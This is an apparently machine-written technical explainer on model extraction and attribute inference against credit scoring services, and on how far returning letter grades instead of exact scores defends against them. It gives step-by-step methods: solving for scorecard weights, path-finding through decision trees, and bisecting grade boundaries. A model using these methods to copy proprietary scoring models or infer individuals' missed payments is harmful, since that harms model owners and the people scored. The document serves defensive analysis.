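# Returning credit grades instead of exact scores as a defence against model extraction

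## Credit scores, grades and the threat of a copied model

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay a loan. Credit bureaus and specialist firms compute scores and sell them to lenders. In each exchange, called a query, the lender submits an applicant's details and the scoring service sends back an answer. The firm usually keeps its scoring formula secret because it paid for the data and staff to develop it, and a rival with the same formula could sell the same scores without that expense.

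But a client who collects enough answers can work out a copy of the formula, and an outsider can sometimes work backwards from a person's score to facts about that person. One countermeasure is to answer with a letter grade, such as B, instead of the exact score the model computes. Engineers call this banding, output coarsening, bucketing or quantisation. It is easy to set up, but how much it protects depends on how the score works and what the attacker wants to copy.

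### From applicant data to points

Many credit scores come from a scorecard, a model that adds up points for each characteristic of the applicant. Analysts usually get the points from logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case repayment. The method works with odds. If 8 out of 9 similar borrowers repay, the odds of repayment are 8 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is convenient because separate influences on it simply add up:

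log-odds = constant + (weight × characteristic) + (weight × characteristic) + …

The analyst picks the weights that best fit the records of past borrowers.

Nobody wants to read log-odds on a loan application, so the analyst rescales them into points. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, give the usual equation:

score = base score + (PDO ÷ ln 2) × (log-odds − ln(base odds))

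The base score and the odds it stands for can be chosen freely. PDO, or "points to double the odds", is how many points the score rises when the odds double. The formula includes ln 2 because doubling the odds adds ln 2 to the log-odds. Sinay and colleagues set a base score of 650 at odds of 4.7 to 1, with a PDO of 30. On that scale, 680 means 9.4 to 1 and 620 means about 2.35 to 1.

Their own machine-learning model gave a raw output between 0 and 1, which had to be converted to log-odds. To do this, they sorted about 20,000 loans into 20 intervals by raw output, measured the odds in each interval, and fitted a curve from raw output to log-odds. With a straight line, loans that scored around 650 had odds of 6.6 to 1 instead of the intended 4.7 to 1. With a cubic curve, the odds were 4.3 to 1. A score therefore matches its intended odds only as closely as the curve fits the data. Logistic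 regression doesn't need this step because it produces log-odds directly.

An invented scorecard with three characteristics keeps the arithmetic manageable:

S = 520 − 1.2u + 4t − 15m

Here u is card utilisation, the percentage of the applicant's card limit in use (0 to 100); t is years of credit history (0 to 30); and m is missed payments in the past two years (0 to 6). Scores run from 310 to 640. A commercial scorecard typically has ten to fifteen characteristics and assigns points to each range of values separately, but adds up the points in the same way.

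Take an applicant who uses half her card limit, has ten years of history and has missed no payments. Her score is 520 − 60 + 40 − 0 = 500. To attach odds to that number, suppose that 520 stands for odds of 8 to 1 and that the PDO is 40. One unit of log-odds is then worth 40 ÷ 0.693, or 57.7 points, and the regression behind the scorecard is

log-odds = 2.079 − 0.0208u + 0.0693t − 0.260m

This applicant's log-odds of repayment are 1.73, which means odds of about 5.7 to 1, or an 85% chance. One missed payment would lower her score by 15 points and her odds by about 23%. The owner's secret is four numbers: 520, 1.2, 4 and 15.

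### Grades in place of scores

Banding assigns a grade to every score. Four cut-offs (the scores at which one grade ends and the next begins) divide this scorecard's scale into five grades. The odds in the table follow from the scaling above.

| Grade | Exact score | Odds of repayment | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 and over | 32 to 1 or better | 97% or more |
| B | 560 to under 600 | from 16 to 1 to just under 32 to 1 | 94% to 97% |
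| C | 520 to under 560 | from 8 to 1 to just under 16 to 1 | 89% to 94% |
| D | 480 to under 520 | from 4 to 1 to just under 8 to 1 | 80% to 89% |
| E | under 480 | worse than 4 to 1 | under 80% |

The applicant with 500 points gets a D, and so does someone with 20% utilisation, five years of history and two missed payments, who scores 486. Nobody can tell the two apart from the grade alone, even though the safest person in grade D has almost twice the odds of repaying as the riskiest.

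Many services already return grades or ranks, but they cite ease of use and consistency as reasons, not security. Creditsafe, which sells reports on companies, grades their risk from A to D and marks unrated companies E. It explains in *International Credit Reports* that not all countries use a 1–100 score, so a common set of letters makes companies easier to compare across borders. The credit insurer Allianz Trade ranks companies from 1 to 10. It explains in *Building a network of creditworthy partners* that finance and procurement teams with hundreds or thousands of companies to check have no time for an in-depth report on each.

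Prosper, an American online marketplace where investors fund personal loans, gives each loan request one of seven letter ratings, each corresponding to a range of estimated annual losses. In the prospectus for its loan notes, Prosper (2025) says the benefit of this system is consistency. Investors also see the applicant's credit score range and a separate Prosper Score, so Prosper is unlikely to be using the letters to withhold information from them.

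Prosper once withheld more, showing a borrower's exact credit score to neither lenders nor the borrower. It sorted borrowers into seven credit categories, six of them 40 points wide. In *Screening Peers Softly*, Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues (2013) studied loan requests made under this system from February 2007 to October 2008. Lenders could see other information, such as past delinquencies, income and the borrower's stated reason for needing the money. The researchers had the exact scores under a non-disclosure agreement and compared them with the interest rates that lenders set. Within a category, lenders had inferred about a third of the difference in creditworthiness that the exact score captures. Borrowers at the top of a typical category got rates 1.4 percentage points lower than those at the bottom.

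Those lenders were judging particular borrowers and had no interest in the scoring formula, so they were not copying a model. Their example still gives reason to doubt that a grade hides where a person stands within it, since people who see a grade often see much else about the applicant.

South Korea has gone in the opposite direction, from grades to scores. Its financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, announced in *Government Prepares to Introduce Points-Based Personal Credit Scoring System* (2020) that scores from 1 to 1,000 would replace ten rating bands in January 2021. The regulator aimed to reduce the "threshold effect", in which a tiny difference in score puts two similar borrowers on opposite sides of a cut-off.

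### What counts as a copy

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker with "black-box" access, who can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model, and who tries to learn a model that closely approximates it. The copy is called the surrogate or, in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a substitute model. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) does not count stealing the model's file from a server as model extraction, and returning grades instead of exact scores would not prevent that kind of theft.

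The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the original. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, state it as a formula over a reference set of inputs:

fidelity = number of inputs on which the two models agree ÷ number of inputs

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) stresses that fidelity is different from accuracy. If a lender's model wrongly marks down a group of reliable borrowers, a high-fidelity surrogate repeats the mistake, while a high-accuracy one avoids it. Fidelity is highest when the two models agree on every possible input, which is called functional equivalence.

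With credit scores, "the same answer" can mean the same exact score or the same grade. Suppose an attacker's surrogate is 525 − 1.2u + 4t − 15m, which is five points too high for everyone. Its fidelity on exact scores is zero, but it gives the wrong grade only to people whose true score is within five points below a cut-off. If scores are spread evenly across grades C and D, that is 5 points in every 40, so fidelity on grades in that range is 87.5%. For numerical outputs, a measure of closeness makes more sense than strict agreement, and the experiments in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* use R², which equals 1 when the surrogate's numbers match the original's perfectly. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity relative to a chosen population of inputs and test of similarity, and a percentage quoted without both is hard to interpret.

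A surrogate can also be perfect on grades and wrong about every score. Dividing every number in the scorecard by ten gives 52 − 0.12u + 0.4t − 1.5m, with cut-offs at 60, 56, 52 and 48. Every applicant still gets the right grade, but the applicant with 500 points now has 50. An attacker who sees only grades cannot tell this version from the original unless the owner publishes the cut-offs. By contrast, anyone with the formula for exact scores needs only the cut-offs to reproduce the grades. Banding may therefore protect the exact scores while leaving the grades open to copying. Even the protection of the scores can be weaker than it looks, because the rescaled scorecard still ranks all applicants correctly, and the ranking may be most of what a buyer of scores is paying for.

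High overall fidelity does not guarantee agreement about a given person, either. Baltz and colleagues extracted neural networks trained on US census data, then made thousands of slightly altered versions of each surrogate by randomly switching off small parts of it. When predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, fidelity to the original stayed above 91% with one attack and mostly above 85% with another. Yet between 20% and 74% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one of the mildly altered versions. This range overstates the disagreement, because one conflicting version among 5,000 is enough for a person to count. The most divergent version is a better guide, and it disagreed with the surrogate on 8% to 10% of people. A scorecard with four unknown numbers should vary much less than these networks, which had a thousand hidden units.

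Model inversion, by contrast, targets the people in the data. The attacker uses a model's outputs to infer personal data about an individual or to reconstruct the data that trained the model. The form that matters most for credit is attribute inference, in which the attacker knows most of a person's details and infers a missing one, such as the number of missed payments. The term's usage varies, though; NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists attribute inference separately in its classification of attacks on machine learning and reserves "model inversion" for reconstructing typical members of a class in the training data. But in the early case recounted in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Fredrikson and colleagues used a medical model to learn sensitive genomic information about individuals, which is much closer to attribute inference.

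### Who would want a copy, and what they can see

Tramèr and colleagues list three motives for extracting models from machine-learning services in general: to avoid paying for queries, to get at private training data, and to evade a model that detects bad behaviour. In credit scoring, these motives suggest four kinds of attacker with quite different needs.

A competitor that wants to sell a rival score can open a client account, or borrow someone else's, submit real or invented applicants, and see whatever a client sees. It has little use for the original's mistakes but wants a model that ranks people finely, so the order of applicants within a grade is valuable to it. Such copying can be quick. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a decision tree trained on a public set of German credit data from the online service BigML with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes, and the copy matched the original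 on every input they tested. They had set up the target themselves, in their own account, and the service returned confidence values along with each label, so the case is a better guide to copying from exact scores than from grades.

A client that wants to stop paying fees can copy the model more easily because it already submits real applicants every day, keeps the answers, and eventually learns which applicants repaid. The copy pays for itself once the fees it saves exceed the cost of building it. If the client's lending rules use only grades, a copy that reproduces the grades can replace the service entirely, and the client doesn't need the exact scores that banding withholds.

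Applicants, and brokers acting for them, have a narrower aim, which is to get one person over the next cut-off. For the applicant with 500 points, reducing card utilisation from 50% to 33% gives 520.4 and a C. She only needs to know that 33% is enough, not the formula. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the attacker writes the model's inputs, from indirect ones, in which the service derives the inputs from something else. A broker who types a utilisation figure into a form is querying directly, and can do so as often as the service allows. An applicant whose figures come from a credit bureau is querying indirectly, so she has to pay down the card and wait for her file to change. But she may receive reason codes, a short list of the main factors that lowered her score, where the law or the lender's practice provides for them.

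Someone seeking personal data, such as a landlord or an estranged relative, may know a person's card balance and length of credit history and want to find out how many payments they have missed. This attacker needs the person's score or grade and some knowledge of the scoring formula, which they can first get through extraction. According to NIST, extraction is often a step toward other attacks. With a copy of the model, the attacker can privately test every possible number of missed payments and keep those consistent with the person's score or grade. An exact score usually leaves fewer possibilities than a grade.

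## What an exact score reveals and what a grade withholds

Someone who knows all of a person's details and their exact score learns something about the scoring formula. If the formula is a scorecard, they can recover all of it from the details and scores of a handful of people.

### Four applicants, four equations

Suppose a client knows that the service adds up points for card utilisation (u), years of history (t) and missed payments (m), but doesn't know how many points each is worth. The client can write the unknown scorecard as

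S = w₀ + w₁u + w₂t + w₃m

and look for the four values of w. Each query supplies u, t, m and S, which makes it one linear equation in the four unknowns. The client puts four ordinary applicants through the service:

| Applicant | Utilisation (u) | Years (t) | Missed payments (m) | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 540 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 509 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 486 |

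Applicants 1 and 2 differ only in their history. Ten more years bring 40 more points, so w₂ = 4. Subtracting applicant 1's equation from applicant 3's gives −20w₁ + w₃ = 9. Doing the same for applicant 4 and substituting w₂ = 4 gives −30w₁ + 2w₃ = 6. Only w₁ = −1.2 and w₃ = −15 satisfy both equations. Applicant 1's equation then gives w₀ = 500 + 60 − 40 = 520. The client now has all four of the owner's secret numbers.

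A client who can submit invented applicants can find the weights with almost no algebra. An applicant with zeros in every field scores 520, which is the constant. Changing one field at a time then gives each weight. For example, a single missed payment lowers the score to 505, so the weight on missed payments is −15.

A model with d features has d weights and a constant, so the attack takes d + 1 queries. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, show that it always recovers a linear model perfectly, provided the queries are linearly independent, meaning that no equation follows from the others. An applicant with 50% utilisation, 15 years of history and no missed payments would have been a wasted query, because she is exactly halfway between applicants 1 and 2 and the client could have predicted her score of 520.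 Querying four applicants with no missed payments would also fail, because their scores don't depend on w₃. A client with a few hundred real files is unlikely to have either problem.

Returning the chance of repayment instead of a score doesn't stop the attack. The client can convert it back into log-odds, which are a weighted sum, like the score.

The attacker does have to know which characteristics the model uses and that it adds them up, but can check this with only one more applicant. If the recovered formula predicts this fifth applicant's score, the assumption is probably right. If not, the attacker can try another kind of model on the same answers. Tramèr and colleagues call this approach "extract-and-test".

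### The attack on larger models

In 2016, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all ran prediction services that returned precise confidence values along with their answers. Tramèr and colleagues showed that such values let an attacker copy a model. They trained yes-or-no logistic regression models on six data sets and extracted each with d + 1 queries, where d is the number of features. This took 41 queries on average, from 3 for models with two features to 113 for a model with 112. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion.

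At Google's prices at the time, such an attack cost less than ten cents. The attacker could send all the queries in one batch, since none of them depended on an earlier answer. The number of queries didn't depend on the amount of training data either, so copying a scorecard built from ten million loans takes no more queries than copying one built from a thousand, if both use the same characteristics.

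Commercial scorecards take more queries to extract than the invented one because they assign points to each range of values separately. A scorecard with twelve characteristics and five ranges for each has 49 unknown numbers: one constant, plus four differences for each characteristic. An attacker who knows where the ranges begin and end needs 49 queries.

An attacker who doesn't know the ranges into which a model sorts its inputs can find them. Amazon's service sorted numerical inputs into ranges by default, much as a scorecard does. Tramèr and colleagues varied each input until the output changed, which located the edges of the ranges, and then solved the equations. Ranges considerably increase the number of queries needed, but the whole attack on a model that predicted income from US census data still took only 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

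Neural networks don't give linear equations, but an attacker can still search numerically for parameters that reproduce the answers. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a small network that had 2,225 parameters. A copy made with 2,225 queries agreed with the original on 98.7% of test cases, and one made with 11,125 queries agreed on 99.96%. Each answer contained five probabilities, so each query revealed more than a single credit score would. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that equation solving usually takes one to four queries per parameter, depending on the type of model.

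### How a score gives away a path through a tree

Equation solving fails on a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of questions and gives the same score to everyone who ends up in the same place, called a leaf. Raising an applicant's utilisation may do nothing to her score for a long stretch and then make it jump. But the scores give the tree away in another manner. Here is an invented tree with four leaves:

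| Missed payments | Years of history | Utilisation | Exact score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | any | any | 455 | E |
| 0 or 1 | over 8 | any | 618 | A |
| 0 or 1 | 8 or fewer | 60% or less | 548 | C |
| 0 or 1 | 8 or fewer | over 60% | 531 | C |

Each leaf has a unique score, so the score identifies the leaf and the path the applicant took through the tree. The path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues relies on this fact.

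1. The attacker submits any applicant, say one with 30% utilisation, five years of history and no missed payments, and gets 548.
2. Keeping everything else fixed, the attacker tries utilisation at both extremes. At 0% the score is still 548, but at 100% it is 531, so the tree must split somewhere between 30% and 100%.
3. Halving that interval repeatedly finds the split at 60% in at most seven queries, if utilisation comes in whole percentages.
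4. The same procedure on the other two characteristics finds the splits at eight years and at two missed payments. The attacker now has the complete conditions for the 548 leaf.
5. Each split also leads to an applicant with a new score (531, 618 or 455). The attacker repeats the procedure from each of them until no new scores turn up.

The method needs few queries because each leaf covers a single unbroken range of every numerical characteristic. If 0% and 100% utilisation both lead to the 618 leaf, so does every value in between, and the attacker doesn't need to test them.

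The German credit tree that Tramèr and colleagues extracted from BigML had 26 leaves, 24 of which had a distinctive combination of label and confidence value. The procedure above took 1,722 queries. The 1,150 queries mentioned earlier were for a variant that left fields blank. When the tree reached a check on a blank field, BigML returned the result for that point in the tree. An attacker could therefore start with an empty form and fill in one field at a time. Only the field the tree checked first changed the result, and from there the attacker could work down the tree.

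Leaves that share an answer make path-finding harder. Another BigML tree, which predicted how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers. The basic procedure missed many leaves, and its copy agreed with the original on only 86% of randomly chosen inputs. An attack using queries with blank fields recovered the tree perfectly in 4,013 queries. But BigML's replies also listed the characteristics used along the path, which a credit service has no need to return.

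When a model returns grades, different leaves can give the same answer. In the invented tree, 548 and 531 are both a C, so an attacker who sees only grades never discovers the split on utilisation. The copy gets every grade right but misses a difference of 17 points. In a larger tree the attacker loses more, because a C at both ends of a range no longer rules out a B in the middle. For trees of yes-or-no questions, Tramèr and colleagues calculate that an attacker who can tell the leaves apart can save an exponential number of queries compared with the best method they knew for labels alone.

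Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, point out another limit of path-finding: it doesn't work on random forests, because a forest combines the answers of many trees and no output belongs to one leaf. Their own attack works on forests and needs far fewer queries than path-finding on single trees, but it relies on the service explaining its decisions.

### From equations to inequalities

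Suppose now that the scorecard service returns grades and publishes its cut-offs. Applicant 1 comes back as a D, and all that the client can write down is

480 ≤ w₀ + 50w₁ + 10w₂ < 520

A grade gives the attacker a pair of inequalities instead of the equation that an exact score would give. An A or an E gives only one inequality, because there is no cut-off above A or below E.

To see what inequalities are worth, imagine that the client already knows everything except the number of points that each percentage point of utilisation costs. Call it b; its true value is 1.2. One exact score from anyone with a card balance would settle it. Grades take longer:

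| Utilisation | Years | Missed payments | Grade | What the grade implies | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 | D | 0.80 < b ≤ 1.60 | 0.80 to 1.60 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | C | 1.14 < b ≤ 1.71 | 1.14 to 1.60 |
| 90 | 30 | 0 | C | 0.89 < b ≤ 1.33 | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | E | b > 0.80 | 1.14 to 1.33 |

After three queries, the range is about a quarter of its original width. The fourth query doesn't narrow it further, because the client already knew that b was above 0.80. This is typical of learning from labels. *Solving 0-1 Integer Programs with Unknown Knapsack Constraints Using Membership Oracles* (2024) explains that each new answer either shrinks the set of models that fit or leaves it unchanged.

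With two unknown weights, each middle grade confines the possible models to a strip of the plane, and the client can narrow them down to the area where all the strips overlap. With four unknowns, the strips become four-dimensional slabs, and the true scorecard lies somewhere inside the many-sided region where they overlap.

Engineers who reconstruct signals from rounded measurements have studied how fast a region like this one shrinks as measurements are added. Powell and Whitehouse (2014), in *Error bounds for consistent reconstruction*, consider measurements that are off by at most a fixed amount, as a score is when the client takes it to be the midpoint of its grade. They prove that with N random measurements, the typical distance from the truth to the farthest point of the region shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The error of an ordinary linear fit to the same measurements shrinks only in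 proportion to 1/√N. A hundred times as many queries would therefore make the error about a hundred times smaller for an attacker who uses the inequalities, but only about ten times smaller for one who fits a line through the midpoints.

The distance is also proportional to the size of the measurement error, so doubling the width of every grade would roughly double the number of queries needed for a given precision. Real applicants aren't random in the way the proof requires, and the top and bottom grades are open-ended, so these results are more useful as a guide to the rate than as a forecast.

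The client may not need to find the exact weights. Applicants 1 and 4 both have a D. An applicant exactly halfway between them, with 35% utilisation, seven and a half years of history and one missed payment, must also have a D, whatever the weights are. The client can also extrapolate. If lowering applicant 1's utilisation from 50% to 30% gives a C, raising it to 70% cannot also give a C.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a general test for models that answer yes or no. Among all the models that fit the answers so far, the client finds the one most favourable to a new applicant. If even that model's answer is "no", the client knows the real model's answer without asking. The test is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, and it also applies to logistic regression.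 For a graded scorecard, the client can run it once for each cut-off. A client who only wants to reproduce grades can stop while the weights are still uncertain, as soon as the remaining models agree about nearly all applicants.

If the owner keeps the cut-offs secret, there are four more unknowns, making eight in all. But the client can't detect a shift or stretch of the whole scale, such as dividing the scorecard by ten, so it has to find six numbers, instead of the four it needs when the cut-offs are known.

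### Counting what each answer can carry

A grade can reveal only a limited amount of information, however cleverly someone chooses the applicant. Information theory measures this information in bits, and one bit halves the number of possibilities. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) applies the measure to a set of possible models, where an audit that narrows 1,000 candidate models to 20 has revealed log₂(1000 ÷ 20), or about 5.64 bits.

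A grade with five possible values carries at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. A whole-number score from 310 to 640 has 331 possible values, so it carries at most 8.4 bits.

An attacker who wants each of the scorecard's four numbers to 10 bits of precision must pick one of 1,024 values for each, which is about enough to find a weight between 0 and 10 to the nearest hundredth. The four numbers together take 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible scorecards. Seventeen answers, each one of five grades, can form only 5¹⁷ sequences, or about 763 billion, which is too few to give each scorecard its own. Any method therefore needs at least 18 graded answers, which allow 3.8 trillion sequences, to be sure of identifying the scorecard.

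By the same count, whole-number scores require at least five answers, one more than the four-equation attack, which assumed that the service doesn't round its scores. Rounding made no difference for the four applicants above because their scores happened to be whole numbers.

An attacker will normally need more than 18 queries, because 18 is a lower bound that assumes every grade yields the full 2.32 bits. If an attacker could get that much from each grade, banding would raise the number of queries from five to 18, less than a fourfold increase, which is not much of an obstacle.

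The attacker can reach the bound only if the five grades are equally likely at every query, given everything learned so far. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, explains why this is difficult even with yes-or-no answers. Picking out one of N possibilities takes at least log₂ N answers, and looking up a name in a sorted list comes close to this because each question can split the remaining names in half. Models that divide people along a straight boundary have no such natural order, and there may be no applicant whom half of the remaining models would classify as yes and half as no. Splitting the models into five equal parts is even harder.

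Extraction also gets harder as the attack goes on. Once the remaining models disagree about each applicant's score by less than 40 points, the width of a middle grade, only two grades are possible for any one applicant, so no answer can give the attacker more than one bit. If the utilisation weight were the only unknown, the attacker would reach this stage after narrowing it to within 0.4 points, since 0.4 × 100 is 40. At a precision of one hundredth, about 40 values would remain possible, so more than half of the weight's 10 bits would have to come from these less informative answers. An attacker can still do fairly well by varying an input until the grade changes, which finds the applicants on whom the remaining models disagree.

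Grades cannot reveal the weights to unlimited precision. If all three characteristics are whole numbers, there are only 101 × 31 × 7 = 21,917 different applicants. A scorecard with a utilisation weight of 1.199 gives each of them the same grade as one with a weight of 1.2, so no number of queries could tell the two scorecards apart. The difference would hardly matter to a thief, because it never changes a score by more than a tenth of a point.

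### When most applicants get the same grade

The figure of 2.32 bits also assumes that all five grades are equally common. An answer that the attacker could have guessed carries little information, and if most applicants get an A, another A is no surprise. The average information in a grade is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₅ log₂ p₅)

where each p is the share of applicants with that grade. H is highest when the shares are equal.

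For the general population, the loss is small. FICO, whose credit scores are the most widely used in America, has five named ranges, from poor to exceptional. PaymentsJournal's *where do consumers fall across credit score ranges* reports that they contained 37.9, 39.8, 54.5, 73.4 and 61.4 million people in 2025. These shares give 2.28 bits per answer, and the minimum is still 18 queries. The shares also seem stable, because Experian's *How Many Americans Have an 800 Credit Score or Greater?* puts 14.9% of consumers in the lowest range and 23% in the highest, close to the PaymentsJournal proportions.

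A particular lender's applicants can have much more similar grades. If 70% get an A, 15% a B, 8% a C, 5% a D and 2% an E, each answer gives 1.39 bits on average, so getting 40 bits takes at least 29 answers. This higher minimum applies to a client who learns from applicants as they come in, but not to an attacker who makes up applicants and can choose them so that the grades come out more evenly.

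### The model behind the grades

An attacker learns nothing by submitting the same applicant again. Banding is deterministic, so the same input always gets the same grade, and a second D for applicant 1 only repeats an inequality that the attacker already has. By contrast, Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that an attacker can overcome a service that sometimes gives the wrong label on purpose by repeating each query and taking the most common answer, provided that the service is right more than half of the time and makes its errors independently at each query. Grades have no random errors to average away, but they are also never wrong, so the attacker can rely on every inequality without checking it.

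With banding, the service still computes the same score, 520 − 1.2u + 4t − 15m, for each applicant and then looks up the grade. The owner can therefore add banding to a running service without retraining or revalidating anything. However, the protection lasts only as long as every exact score stays hidden. If an old interface or a printed report still shows scores, an attacker can recover the whole formula from the scores of four suitable applicants, even if the service has answered thousands of other queries with only grades.

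Even a routine change of cut-offs can reveal more about an applicant's score. If the owner lowers all four cut-offs by 20 points, announces the new ones and leaves the scorecard unchanged, Applicant 1 moves from a D to a C, which now runs from 500 to under 540. A client who kept the old grade then knows that the applicant's score is at least 500 and below 520, a range half as wide as either grade.

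## How a model can be recovered from grades alone

A grade usually leaves 40 points of uncertainty about a score, but almost none at a cut-off. If the slightest rise in an applicant's card utilisation turns her C into a D, her score must be almost exactly 520. An attacker who finds a few such applicants can go back to solving equations. The attacker can find them by boundary search, varying one input until the grade changes and then closing in on the point of change.

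### Closing in on a cut-off

Suppose the service publishes its cut-offs, accepts invented applicants and takes utilisation figures with decimals. The attacker makes up an applicant with ten years of credit history and no missed payments. She gets a B at 0% utilisation and an E at 100%. Her grade must change from C to D somewhere in between, and the attacker finds that point by bisection, which means repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

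| Query | Utilisation tried | Grade | C turns into D between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | D | 0 and 50 |
| 2 | 25 | C | 25 and 50 |
| 3 | 37.5 | D | 25 and 37.5 |
| 4 | 31.25 | C | 31.25 and 37.5 |
| 5 | 34.38 | D | 31.25 and 34.38 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 33.30 | C | 33.30 and 33.40 |

Ten answers shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024, to a tenth of a percentage point. The true value is 33.3. A similar search finds that D turns into E at 66.7. The two cut-offs, 520 and 480, are 40 points apart, so the score changes by 40 points over 33.3 percentage points of utilisation, or 1.2 points per percentage point. The grade gets worse as utilisation rises, so the weight is −1.2.

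An attacker can find the other weights by changing one other input at a time and measuring how far the boundary moves. With 11 years of history instead of ten, C turns into D at 36.7% utilisation. That is 3.33 percentage points higher, which is worth 4 points, so each year of history adds 4 points. With ten years and one missed payment, C turns into D at 20.8%, which is 12.5 percentage points lower, so a missed payment lowers the score by 15 points. Any of these boundary applicants also gives the constant. At 33.3% utilisation and ten years, the 40 points subtracted for utilisation cancel the 40 added for history, so the constant equals the boundary score of 520.

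Four bisections of about ten queries each replace the four exact scores. The total of about forty queries is roughly twice the theoretical minimum of 18, because each answer in a bisection gives only one bit of information.

A careful attacker would change the history by more than one year. With a one-year change, an error of 0.1 in the position of each boundary could cause an error of about 0.13 in the weight on history, or almost four points for someone with 30 years of history. Comparing ten years with 20 moves the boundary by 33.3 percentage points instead of 3.33, which reduces the possible error in the weight to about 0.02. Finding each further decimal place in a boundary's position takes three or four more queries.

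### What published cut-offs add

If the owner keeps the cut-offs secret, the attacker can still find where the grades change, but doesn't know that 33.3 percentage points of utilisation are worth 40 points. What the attacker does know is that a year of history offsets 3.33 percentage points of utilisation and that a missed payment is as bad as 12.5 of them. That is enough to write a scorecard in units of utilisation:

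R = −u + 3.33t − 12.5m

On this scale, an A starts at 66.7, a B at 33.3, a C at 0 and a D at −33.3. The applicant with 50% utilisation and ten years of history has an R of −16.7, which correctly gives a D. Building this copy takes six bisections, one for each of the four cut-offs and one each for history and missed payments. Some of these bisections need an applicant with more than ten years of history, because nobody with ten years can get an A.

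R = (exact score − 520) / 1.2, so apart from small search errors it ranks and grades all applicants correctly. The attacker lacks only the scale and the starting point, and two different exact scores from any source would supply both. A client with repayment records may not want them, because it can measure the odds of repayment at different values of R. It would find that the odds double every 33.3 units, which is more useful for lending than the owner's points. Keeping the cut-offs secret therefore protects little beyond the numbers printed on the owner's reports.

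Engineers who reconstruct signals from yes-or-no measurements have the same problem. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) explains that a signal's overall size can't be recovered from such measurements unless known shifts are added before measuring. Published cut-offs serve as the known shifts. With random measurements, the paper's method needs about four times as many to halve the error in the size. An attacker using bisection chooses where to measure, so each extra query halves the error in a boundary's position.

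### One line or several

Some lenders return only "approve" or "decline". Suppose the cut-off is publicly known to be 520. The scorecard 520 − 2.4u + 8t − 30m doubles every applicant's distance from the cut-off but moves nobody across it, so it makes exactly the same decisions as the original. An attacker cannot tell the two apart with any number of queries, and so cannot recover the scale from one cut-off, published or not. Recovering the scale takes two cut-offs a known distance apart.

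The attacker can still recover the relative weights with three bisections. Those weights are enough to rank every applicant, including those whom the lender approves with 100 points to spare. Although the answers concern only one line, a linear scorecard uses the same weights everywhere, so the weights recovered at that line also apply far from it.

Each extra grade adds a boundary, which the attacker has to search for if the cut-offs are secret. Ten grades have nine cut-offs, so copying the model takes 11 bisections instead of six. If the cut-offs are public, four boundary points are enough however many grades there are. In that case, extra grades help the attacker slightly, because every applicant is near a boundary and each search can start from a shorter interval.

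### Lowd and Meek's algorithm

Boundary search goes back to work on spam. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter with as little rewriting as possible. The filter is a linear classifier, which adds up weights for a message's features and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer starts with one message that gets through and one that is blocked, and sees only whether each new message gets through. For features that can take any numerical value, the algorithm works as follows.

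1. Change the features of the blocked message to match the other message, one at a time, until the filter's answer flips. The last feature changed must have a weight other than zero. This takes at most one query per feature.
2. Set that feature's weight to 1 or −1, depending on the direction of its effect. This loses nothing, because the answers cannot reveal the scale anyway.
3. Bisect along the same feature to get very close to the boundary, then move one unit away from it.
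4. Change another feature in growing steps until the answer flips, and bisect to find the exact change needed. If it takes five units to make up for one unit of the original feature, the weight is a fifth as large. Repeat for every remaining feature.
5. If even a very large change makes no difference, treat the weight as zero.

Lowd and Meek prove that this method finds every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, for any ε > 0, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The number of queries per feature depends on the logarithm of 1/ε, so halving the error takes about one more query. It also depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the weights, because the attacker has to move further along a feature with a small weight. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the total for d features as O(d log(1/(aε))), which means it grows at most in proportion to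 d log(1/(aε)), where a is the size of the smallest weight divided by the length of the whole weight vector.

The proof assumes a linear model, a filter that always gives the same answer to the same input, and an attacker who knows the features and can set them to any value. Lowd and Meek call the last assumption an idealisation. In the running scorecard, for example, an applicant one percentage point of utilisation away from a cut-off would need to change history by 0.3 years or missed payments by 0.08 to make up the difference, but no credit service accepts a fraction of a missed payment. The attacker can avoid the problem by changing history and missed payments in whole steps and searching only along utilisation, as in the four bisections above.

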